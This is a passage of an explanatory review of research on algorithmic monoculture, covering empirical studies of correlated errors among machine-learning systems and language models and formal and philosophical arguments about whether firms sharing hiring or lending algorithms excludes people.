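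The researchers first tested the effect of shared training data. They trained three models on US census records to predict whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate sets of people drawn from the same population. Across several datasets and kinds of model, sharing records generally raised *H* but hardly changed average accuracy. The increase was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only group averages could miss it.

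Sharing a foundation model gave less consistent results. In one experiment, models had to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The researchers trained some models from scratch and adapted others from CLIP. Under the hypothesis, the models trained from scratch should have had the least similar failures, but theirs were the most similar. The researchers suggest that these models learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training prevented this in the adapted models.

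The similarity of failures also depended on how the foundation model was adapted. With both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, failures were more alike when the researchers trained only a small classifier on the unchanged model's output than when they fine-tuned the whole model. But with RoBERTa, a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced failures about as similar as full fine-tuning did. The number of shared weights is therefore a poor predictor of how many mistakes applications will share. All the RoBERTa systems used the same foundation model, so that experiment could not show how similar the failures would be without one.

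### Failures of commercial systems

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for shared failures in products already in use. For each of three tasks, they examined three commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using 11 datasets in total. The table shows four of these datasets, and its middle column gives the product of the three systems' error rates.

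| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if errors were independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Sentiment of reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements seldom helped with these cases. Amazon's system classified 303 more of the WAIMAI reviews correctly in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected 78 reviews that all three systems had got wrong, but it also made new mistakes on 78 that the other two got wrong, so the number that all three got wrong did not fall. Across all the improvements studied, cases that the other systems had got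 wrong made up 27% of the possible gains but only about 10% of the actual ones.

People also share mistakes. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin growths that had been biopsied to establish whether they were malignant. The dermatologists' errors coincided even more than the models' did, but only the models showed a racial difference. Compared with the rate expected if their errors were independent, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest.

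The researchers expected shared components to explain some of the commercial systems' failures, but they could not test this because the companies had disclosed too little about how they built the systems.

### Models that different companies built

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They excluded all other questions because accurate models naturally agree on correct answers.

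On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors were random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

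They then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with greater agreement. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement rose by 13.5 points, to about 74%. Shared origins mattered more among the mostly open models on Hugging Face, where coming from the same company added about 7 points and having the same architecture about 8, compared with 5 for the same increase in accuracy.

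The link between accuracy and shared errors suggests that better models will make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this link. If the official answer is wrong, two accurate models may both give the right answer and so appear to share an error.

It can also be hard to tell whether two companies built their models separately. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them, but such close agreement is difficult to explain without a shared component.

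Shared errors also affect how developers measure models. When one model grades another, it marks an answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that such graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones related to the grader, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

### Twenty firms and sixty résumés

To test what this could mean for job applicants, the same researchers had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. People also rated a quarter of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs. The models' departures from the human ratings were strongly correlated, with an average correlation of around 0.65 between two models.

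In a simulation, every firm had the same vacancy and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If every firm used the same model, the same 75% of applicants would be rejected everywhere. With 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, an applicant would have a 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%, chance of being rejected by all of them. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion a single model would cause, but left far more than independent choices would.

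Random choice is an unrealistic standard for hiring because firms want to interview suitable people. If some applicants were plainly unqualified, good recruiters would all reject them. The 20% therefore includes an unknown number of sensible rejections. The simulation also omitted the customised criteria and human judgment that real firms might add. Working out whether applicants are worse off overall would require a model of the whole job market, including how firms and applicants respond.

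### How many opinions ten models are worth

People often combine several judgments in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Suppose that *N* judges' errors all have variance σ² and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*.

With *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges,

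*n* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied this formula to four small language models. Separate runs of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten copies count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 1.5 here. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten different models would count as about 2.2 independent judges.

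The researchers also had copies of one model trade in a simulated prediction market, where the price of a bet reflects the traders' combined opinion. Ten copies reached the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Using 40 copies did not help. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy.

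Part of the correlation came from post-training on preference ratings. In one family of models with published training stages, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The larger version's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%. Although consistency is useful in a single assistant, it makes asking another copy for a second opinion less informative.

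The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had two possible answers. None involved forecasting future events. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the same misconceptions might share more errors on this test than on others.

### Whether AI errors reach human forecasters

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people.

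However, the way Spiro measured error makes high correlations likely. Error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 0.6 for an event that happens has an error of −0.4. Two forecasters who knew nothing and gave every event a probability of 0.5 would both have an error of −0.5 when an event happened and 0.5 when it did not. Their errors would be perfectly correlated even if they had never consulted each other or read the same sources. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects uncertainty about the events, and a fair comparison would apply the same measure to people answering the same questions.

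Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had influenced people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the crowd's forecasts before the launch with its forecasts from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' estimates. But the models' estimates and the crowd's later forecasts were also both closer to the eventual outcomes than the crowd's earlier forecasts were, so he adjusted for the crowd's movement towards the outcomes. After this adjustment, the crowd moved 0.2 points towards the model for every 10 points between the model's estimate and the crowd's earlier forecast, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

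This is weak evidence that no influence exists. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also used the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only a few months and none of the three tested models was publicly available. Metaculus forecasters may also be unusually hard to influence, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'.

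Before ChatGPT was released, the crowd's errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, but a correlation based on five points is very uncertain.

### How much agreement to expect

Each of these studies compares the agreement it found with an expected amount. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of expected amount can determine the conclusion. Garg also helped measure the 60% agreement on HELM.

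The main problem for these measurements is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose three systems each fail on 10% of cases. If all cases are equally hard and the errors are independent, all three will fail together on 0.1% of cases. Now suppose that a quarter of the cases are hard, and each system fails on 35% of those and 1.7% of the rest. The average failure rate is still 10%, and the systems still err independently on each case, but the variation in difficulty alone raises the rate at which all three fail together to about 1.1%, more than ten times higher.

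Toups and colleagues had considered this explanation for the commercial systems. It would account for the results only if about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they thought extreme. They also found that the two dermatology models' errors looked independent on photographs both dermatologists judged correctly, which supports difficulty as part of the explanation. But commercial systems sometimes all misread facial expressions that people found easy.

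Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards using a standard model from educational testing. It gives the probability that model *j* is right on item *i* as

Φ(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>θ<sub>*j*</sub> + *d*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where θ<sub>*j*</sub> is the model's ability, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> reflects how easy the item is, *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much ability matters for it, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They then checked whether the models' errors remained correlated after allowing for these factors. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face it shrank, but some remained.

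Their analysis treats every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a hard item. This removes much of what Kim and colleagues were trying to measure. Whether that is appropriate depends on why models choose the option. If it also misleads people, the question may just be tricky, but if it misleads only language models, their agreement reflects something about how companies build them. People's answers to the same questions would help distinguish these cases.

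The result also depends on which models the researchers include. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. As the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. Very similar models can therefore seem independent when they are compared only with each other.

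Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. In the extreme, a baseline could give each model its own probability of success on each question, which would leave no excess agreement. They therefore recommend choosing baselines for theoretical reasons, trying several, and investigating any differences between the results.

Applying this advice, they could not tell whether the models on HELM share more errors than expected. The models may be independent, or they may be too similar for the method to detect their shared errors. The evidence from Hugging Face was clearer. The models there formed two groups that matched their developers and model families better than any specialisation in subjects such as mathematics, so difficulty alone did not explain their agreement.

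The choice of baseline affects what might help the rejected applicants, though the 20 simulated firms rejected the same number whichever baseline is used. If the models share a mistaken preference because of their training data, a firm that used a differently trained model might interview some of these applicants. If their résumés are hard to judge, another model would probably reject many of them too, and the firm would need better information about them.

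## Formal models of whether shared errors harm people

The résumé simulation counted applicants who got no interview, not people who ended up without a job. Firms compete for the applicants they like, and one firm may hire someone another rejects. Researchers have used simplified job-market models of this competition to study whether sharing an algorithm makes firms hire less able people and whether it leaves more people without a job.

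### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each have one job to fill. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

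As a simple example of what can go wrong, suppose there are three candidates, Ana, who is outstanding, and two others who are ordinary. Every ranking has Ana either first or last. Each firm's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters, and the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring Ana.

| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
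|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The 42% is the average of a firm's chances of getting Ana when it hires first and when it hires second. A firm that hires first gets her 60% of the time. A firm that hires second gets her only if the first firm missed her and its own recruiters did not, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time.

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each firm's chance of hiring Ana is 40%, compared with 42% if both keep their recruiters. Ana's chance of getting a job falls from 84% to 80%. The second firm can correct the first firm's mistake when it has its own recruiter, but repeats it when they share a ranking.

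The result depends on the algorithm being better than the recruiters, but not by too much. Above 84% accuracy, the firms would gain by sharing it. Below 75%, a firm whose competitor used the algorithm would do better to keep its recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same thing can happen whenever rankings meet two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them jointly worse off. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

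The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates whose quality ranges from 0 to 1, firms get an average quality of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another it can help when there are many candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this type and concludes that sharing seems "to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". However, a few people can lose a lot even when total welfare falls only slightly.

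### The objection to being rejected everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman and several co-authors are concerned with those few people. Creel and Hellman accept that one employer can reject applicants for a silly reason, such as the font they used, without wronging them, because they can apply elsewhere. But if most firms use an algorithm with the same quirk, the applicants have nowhere else to go. This is systemic exclusion, which they consider wrong even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every race and gender. Creel writes in the abstract of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025) that a person who keeps meeting the same model "might be wrongly rejected again and again".

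Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, mention a real example of this worry, which Cathy O'Neil described in a 2016 book. Kyle Behm's job applications failed repeatedly, and he eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Creel bases her objection on contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, under which an arrangement is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. She argues that people excluded by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject it if a cheap and practical alternative would reduce the exclusion rather than shift it to others. She favours having each firm add some randomness to its decisions.

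### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Manish Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 paper) doubt that using many algorithms would reduce exclusion from jobs. Even if every firm uses the same ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm may be hired by another, because once the first firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up gets the next job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without work however many algorithms the firms use.

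They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first. If nothing is known about the algorithms, every ranking is equally likely.

| | Possible cases | Cases in which C gets no job | C's chance of getting no job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared ranking | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Two separate rankings | 6 × 6 = 36 | 12 | 1/3 |

When the firms share a ranking, C gets no job only if that ranking puts C last, as two of the six possible rankings do. When they rank separately, C gets no job only if Firm 1 puts A or B first, as four of its six rankings do, and Firm 2 ranks the other of those two above C, as three of its six do. That happens in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is the same one-third share as with a shared ranking. The same calculation applies to A and B.

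The chances are equal because the rankings in this example contain no information about the candidates. When rankings do contain such information, sharing an algorithm can change who goes without a job, though not how many people do. In the earlier example, one of the three candidates is always left without a job. When both firms adopt the algorithm, the chance that this is Ana rises from 16% to 20%, and the chance that it is one of the two ordinary candidates falls by the same amount.

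### Bias against a group

Exclusion would be more worrying if sharing an algorithm made it more likely that an entire racial or religious group went without jobs. Hedden and Raghavan point out that many different algorithms can also exclude a group, even if none of them ranks its members at the bottom. Sharing therefore doesn't obviously raise the risk, even though one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to all be biased against that group.

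Suppose C and D belong to one group, and A and B do not. Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, D, B, and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, D, A. Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires B, so neither C nor D gets a job, although both firms ranked them second and third. If both firms had used the same ranking, whichever it was, C would have gotten a job.

The answer therefore depends on what is known about the algorithms. If each available algorithm ranks one group or another at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that some group gets nothing, while using several with different biases leaves every group a chance. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but several together might. Hedden and Raghavan find neither assumption clearly more realistic. But if developers train their algorithms on similar data, the algorithms may all be biased against the same group, and using several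 would do little to protect it.

Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect in one shared algorithm than in the combined effect of many. That helps only if somebody outside the company can examine the algorithm.

### When the number of places is not fixed

Suppose that five banks lend to everyone who scores above a threshold, and that each wrongly refuses 30% of the people who would repay. The share of those people refused by all five banks is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%, if the banks' errors are independent, but 30% if the banks share a score.

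Hedden and Raghavan accept this kind of arithmetic but object to the comparison. Using the same threshold in both cases assumes that the banks make more loans when they use different algorithms. If the banks have a set amount to lend, those that approve too few borrowers will lower their thresholds. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, prove that this happens in a job market with a fixed number of posts, where candidates need a lower score when firms share an algorithm.

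The reply is convincing for college places and for many jobs. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to loans, where it is weaker. A bank can choose not to lend to a borrower it expects to lose money on, so its threshold need not fall because other banks have refused the same people. The reply does not work for a benefit that goes to everyone who meets a test. If several benefit programmes relied on the same faulty score, someone it misjudged would lose all of them, and nobody else would gain. A correct medical diagnosis is not scarce either. If every hospital used the same model, a second opinion would repeat the first one's mistake. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

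Film awards are another exception, since every awards show could honour the same actor. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit this, because viewers would lose interest in a show that always repeated an earlier one's choices. A lender could also profit by finding good borrowers whom the shared score overlooks, but it would need information the other lenders lack. Nobody has a similar incentive to find people whom a public benefit programme has wrongly refused.

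### Whether being considered matters in itself

One person can have many interviews but usually only one job. Even if the number of jobs is fixed, firms that use different algorithms will therefore usually interview more people in total than firms that share one, as in the résumé simulation. Creel thinks that interviewing more people matters in itself. In a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan quote, she defines a chance at a job as a score that guarantees "human consideration". By that definition, people whom the algorithm screens out had no chance at the job.

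Screening of this kind is common. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions through one vendor's software fell below its threshold for all ten, more than chance would predict. It also found that a recruiter was unlikely to see applications below the threshold.

Hedden and Raghavan compare screening to a sports season. A team that misses the playoffs can no longer win the championship, but it had a chance when the season began. Likewise, applicants who are screened out had a chance while preparing their applications. Hedden and Raghavan concede that passing the screening stage can bring confidence or interview practice, and that human consideration might be good in itself. But they think such consideration is worth little to someone who never hears about it and does not get the job.

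This addresses Creel's definition better than her concern. A recruiter who reads an application may notice that the algorithm was wrong and hire the person, so being considered can change who gets the job. Hedden and Raghavan mostly study hiring in which algorithms make the whole decision, so their models leave out such corrections. They reason that if this extreme case is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too. But with a shared screening algorithm, recruiters can correct only the mistakes it makes about people it lets through.

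### Unequal chances and repeated exclusion

The objection can also be put in terms of fairness. The philosopher John Broome argues that when people have claims of different strength to something that cannot be divided, each person's chance of getting it should be proportional to the strength of their claim. A fixed shared ranking seems to violate this, because it gives each candidate a chance of either 0 or 1.

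Hedden and Raghavan reply that intermediate chances are not always closer to fair ones. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% comes closer than giving them 50% each. A shared algorithm can also include randomness.

A person who is jobless for one year suffers less than one who is jobless for ten, so it matters whether a shared algorithm keeps excluding the same people. Hedden and Raghavan argue that several different algorithms can also keep excluding the same people. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. The next year both rankings are reversed, and the firms hire C and A, so B is left out again. If the firms had shared one ranking, reversing it would have left out a different person the second year.

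The example shows that repeated exclusion is possible with several algorithms, but not that it is as likely as with a shared one. The likelihood depends on how much each algorithm's ranking changes from year to year. A shared algorithm that marks someone down for a permanent condition, as Behm's apparently did, would keep rejecting that person.

### What many algorithms can find out

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously than exclusion. Ana had a better chance with two groups of recruiters because each might notice what the other had missed. Peng and Garg show how large this benefit can be when there are many firms. In their model, a candidate's score is their true ability plus a random error. Firms that share an algorithm see the same score, while firms with separate algorithms see scores with separate errors. Candidates take the offer they like best.

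With separate algorithms, someone gets a job if their highest score is above the cutoff. When there are many firms, almost everyone gets at least one lucky score, so who gets hired depends mostly on ability. As the number of firms grows, the chance that they hire only the most able candidates approaches 100%. With a shared algorithm, an unlucky score hurts a candidate at every firm, and adding firms does not help. The result for separate algorithms holds only if very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that when large errors are common, separate algorithms select candidates mostly by luck.

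Sharing an algorithm helps the people who do get jobs. Anyone whose shared score is high enough gets an offer from every firm they apply to, so everyone hired in Peng and Garg's model gets their first choice. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that these candidates could use their offers to bargain for higher wages, but Peng and Garg's model does not include wages, and most research on competing offers concerns people who already have a job. Any such gain would go only to the people the algorithm favours.

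Sharing an algorithm also removes the advantage of sending more applications, because an applicant gets the same score at every firm. When firms use separate algorithms, each application is another chance at a lucky score, which helps people who can apply widely.

Separate algorithms may also learn more over time. Suppose firms have tried a few graduates of two training courses, and those from the better course happened to do badly. If all the firms rely on one record, they may stop hiring from that course and never discover their mistake. With separate records, some firms will probably have had better luck with the course and will keep hiring from it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate records identify the better of two options more often than a shared record does.

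Their proof assumes that everyone can choose the same option, but firms cannot all hire the same candidate. A firm whose first choice has taken another job must try somebody else, so firms explore to some extent even when they share a ranking. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information still hired better and made fewer mistakes about who the best candidates were. These simulations assumed that every firm could see how well all the others' employees performed, which firms rarely disclose.

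### Combining the algorithms

As a remedy, Hedden and Raghavan propose combining the separate algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, and letting every firm use the result. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average hired the best people. Firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared a single ordinary algorithm did noticeably worse. The average performs well because every decision uses information from all the algorithms. If 25 scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25 = 0.1.

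This may be hard in practice. One firm might use a personality test and another might look at social media, and collecting both for every candidate could cost more than it is worth. Hedden and Raghavan note that combining the judgments of individual hiring managers would require asking all of them about every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. In the résumé experiment, the models' errors were so strongly correlated that 20 models would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging them would help little, but keeping them separate would not provide many independent assessments either.

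Combining algorithms only partly answers Creel's objection. If the five banks averaged their scores, they might wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers instead of 30%. But all five would refuse the same 10%, whereas five independent algorithms would all refuse only 0.24%. Accuracy matters most when places are limited and the aim is to choose the best candidates. When everyone who qualifies should get something, several less accurate algorithms that make different mistakes may be better.

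### Training models to make different mistakes

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether developers can use a single dataset to produce predictors that are each accurate and have only a small chance of all failing the same person. The answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of good borrowers with unusual finances. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from this group. If that happens, every predictor that developers train on the sample may reject the whole group, however many predictors there are. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600 people, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, keeping the chance of a shared failure below γ requires a sample that grows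 at least in proportion to log(1/γ), whatever the training method.

Other errors come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting weights. If a training run on a given dataset has a 20% chance of producing a model that fails a certain person, five independent runs will all fail that person only 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.03%, of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for methods whose answer about a person depends mostly on these random choices and hardly on which data sample is used. Such methods need a lot of data, so training each model on a separate part of the data is usually more efficient.

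A shared foundation model can add another common source of error. Suppose training a foundation model has a one in five chance of producing a blind spot that makes every application built on it reject a particular person. Two applications will both reject that person 4% of the time if their foundation models were trained separately, and 20% of the time if they share one. Cohen and colleagues note that repeating only the fine-tuning cannot generally repair such a blind spot. The proof does not show how common blind spots are, and in the earlier experiment with celebrity photographs, sharing CLIP did not make failures more alike.

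Their framework also assumes that each person has one correct answer, such as whether they would repay a loan. This assumption suits cases like lending, where Hedden and Raghavan's reply is weakest because approving one good borrower need not mean refusing another, but not hiring for a fixed number of jobs, where some qualified people will be rejected even if every algorithm is perfect.
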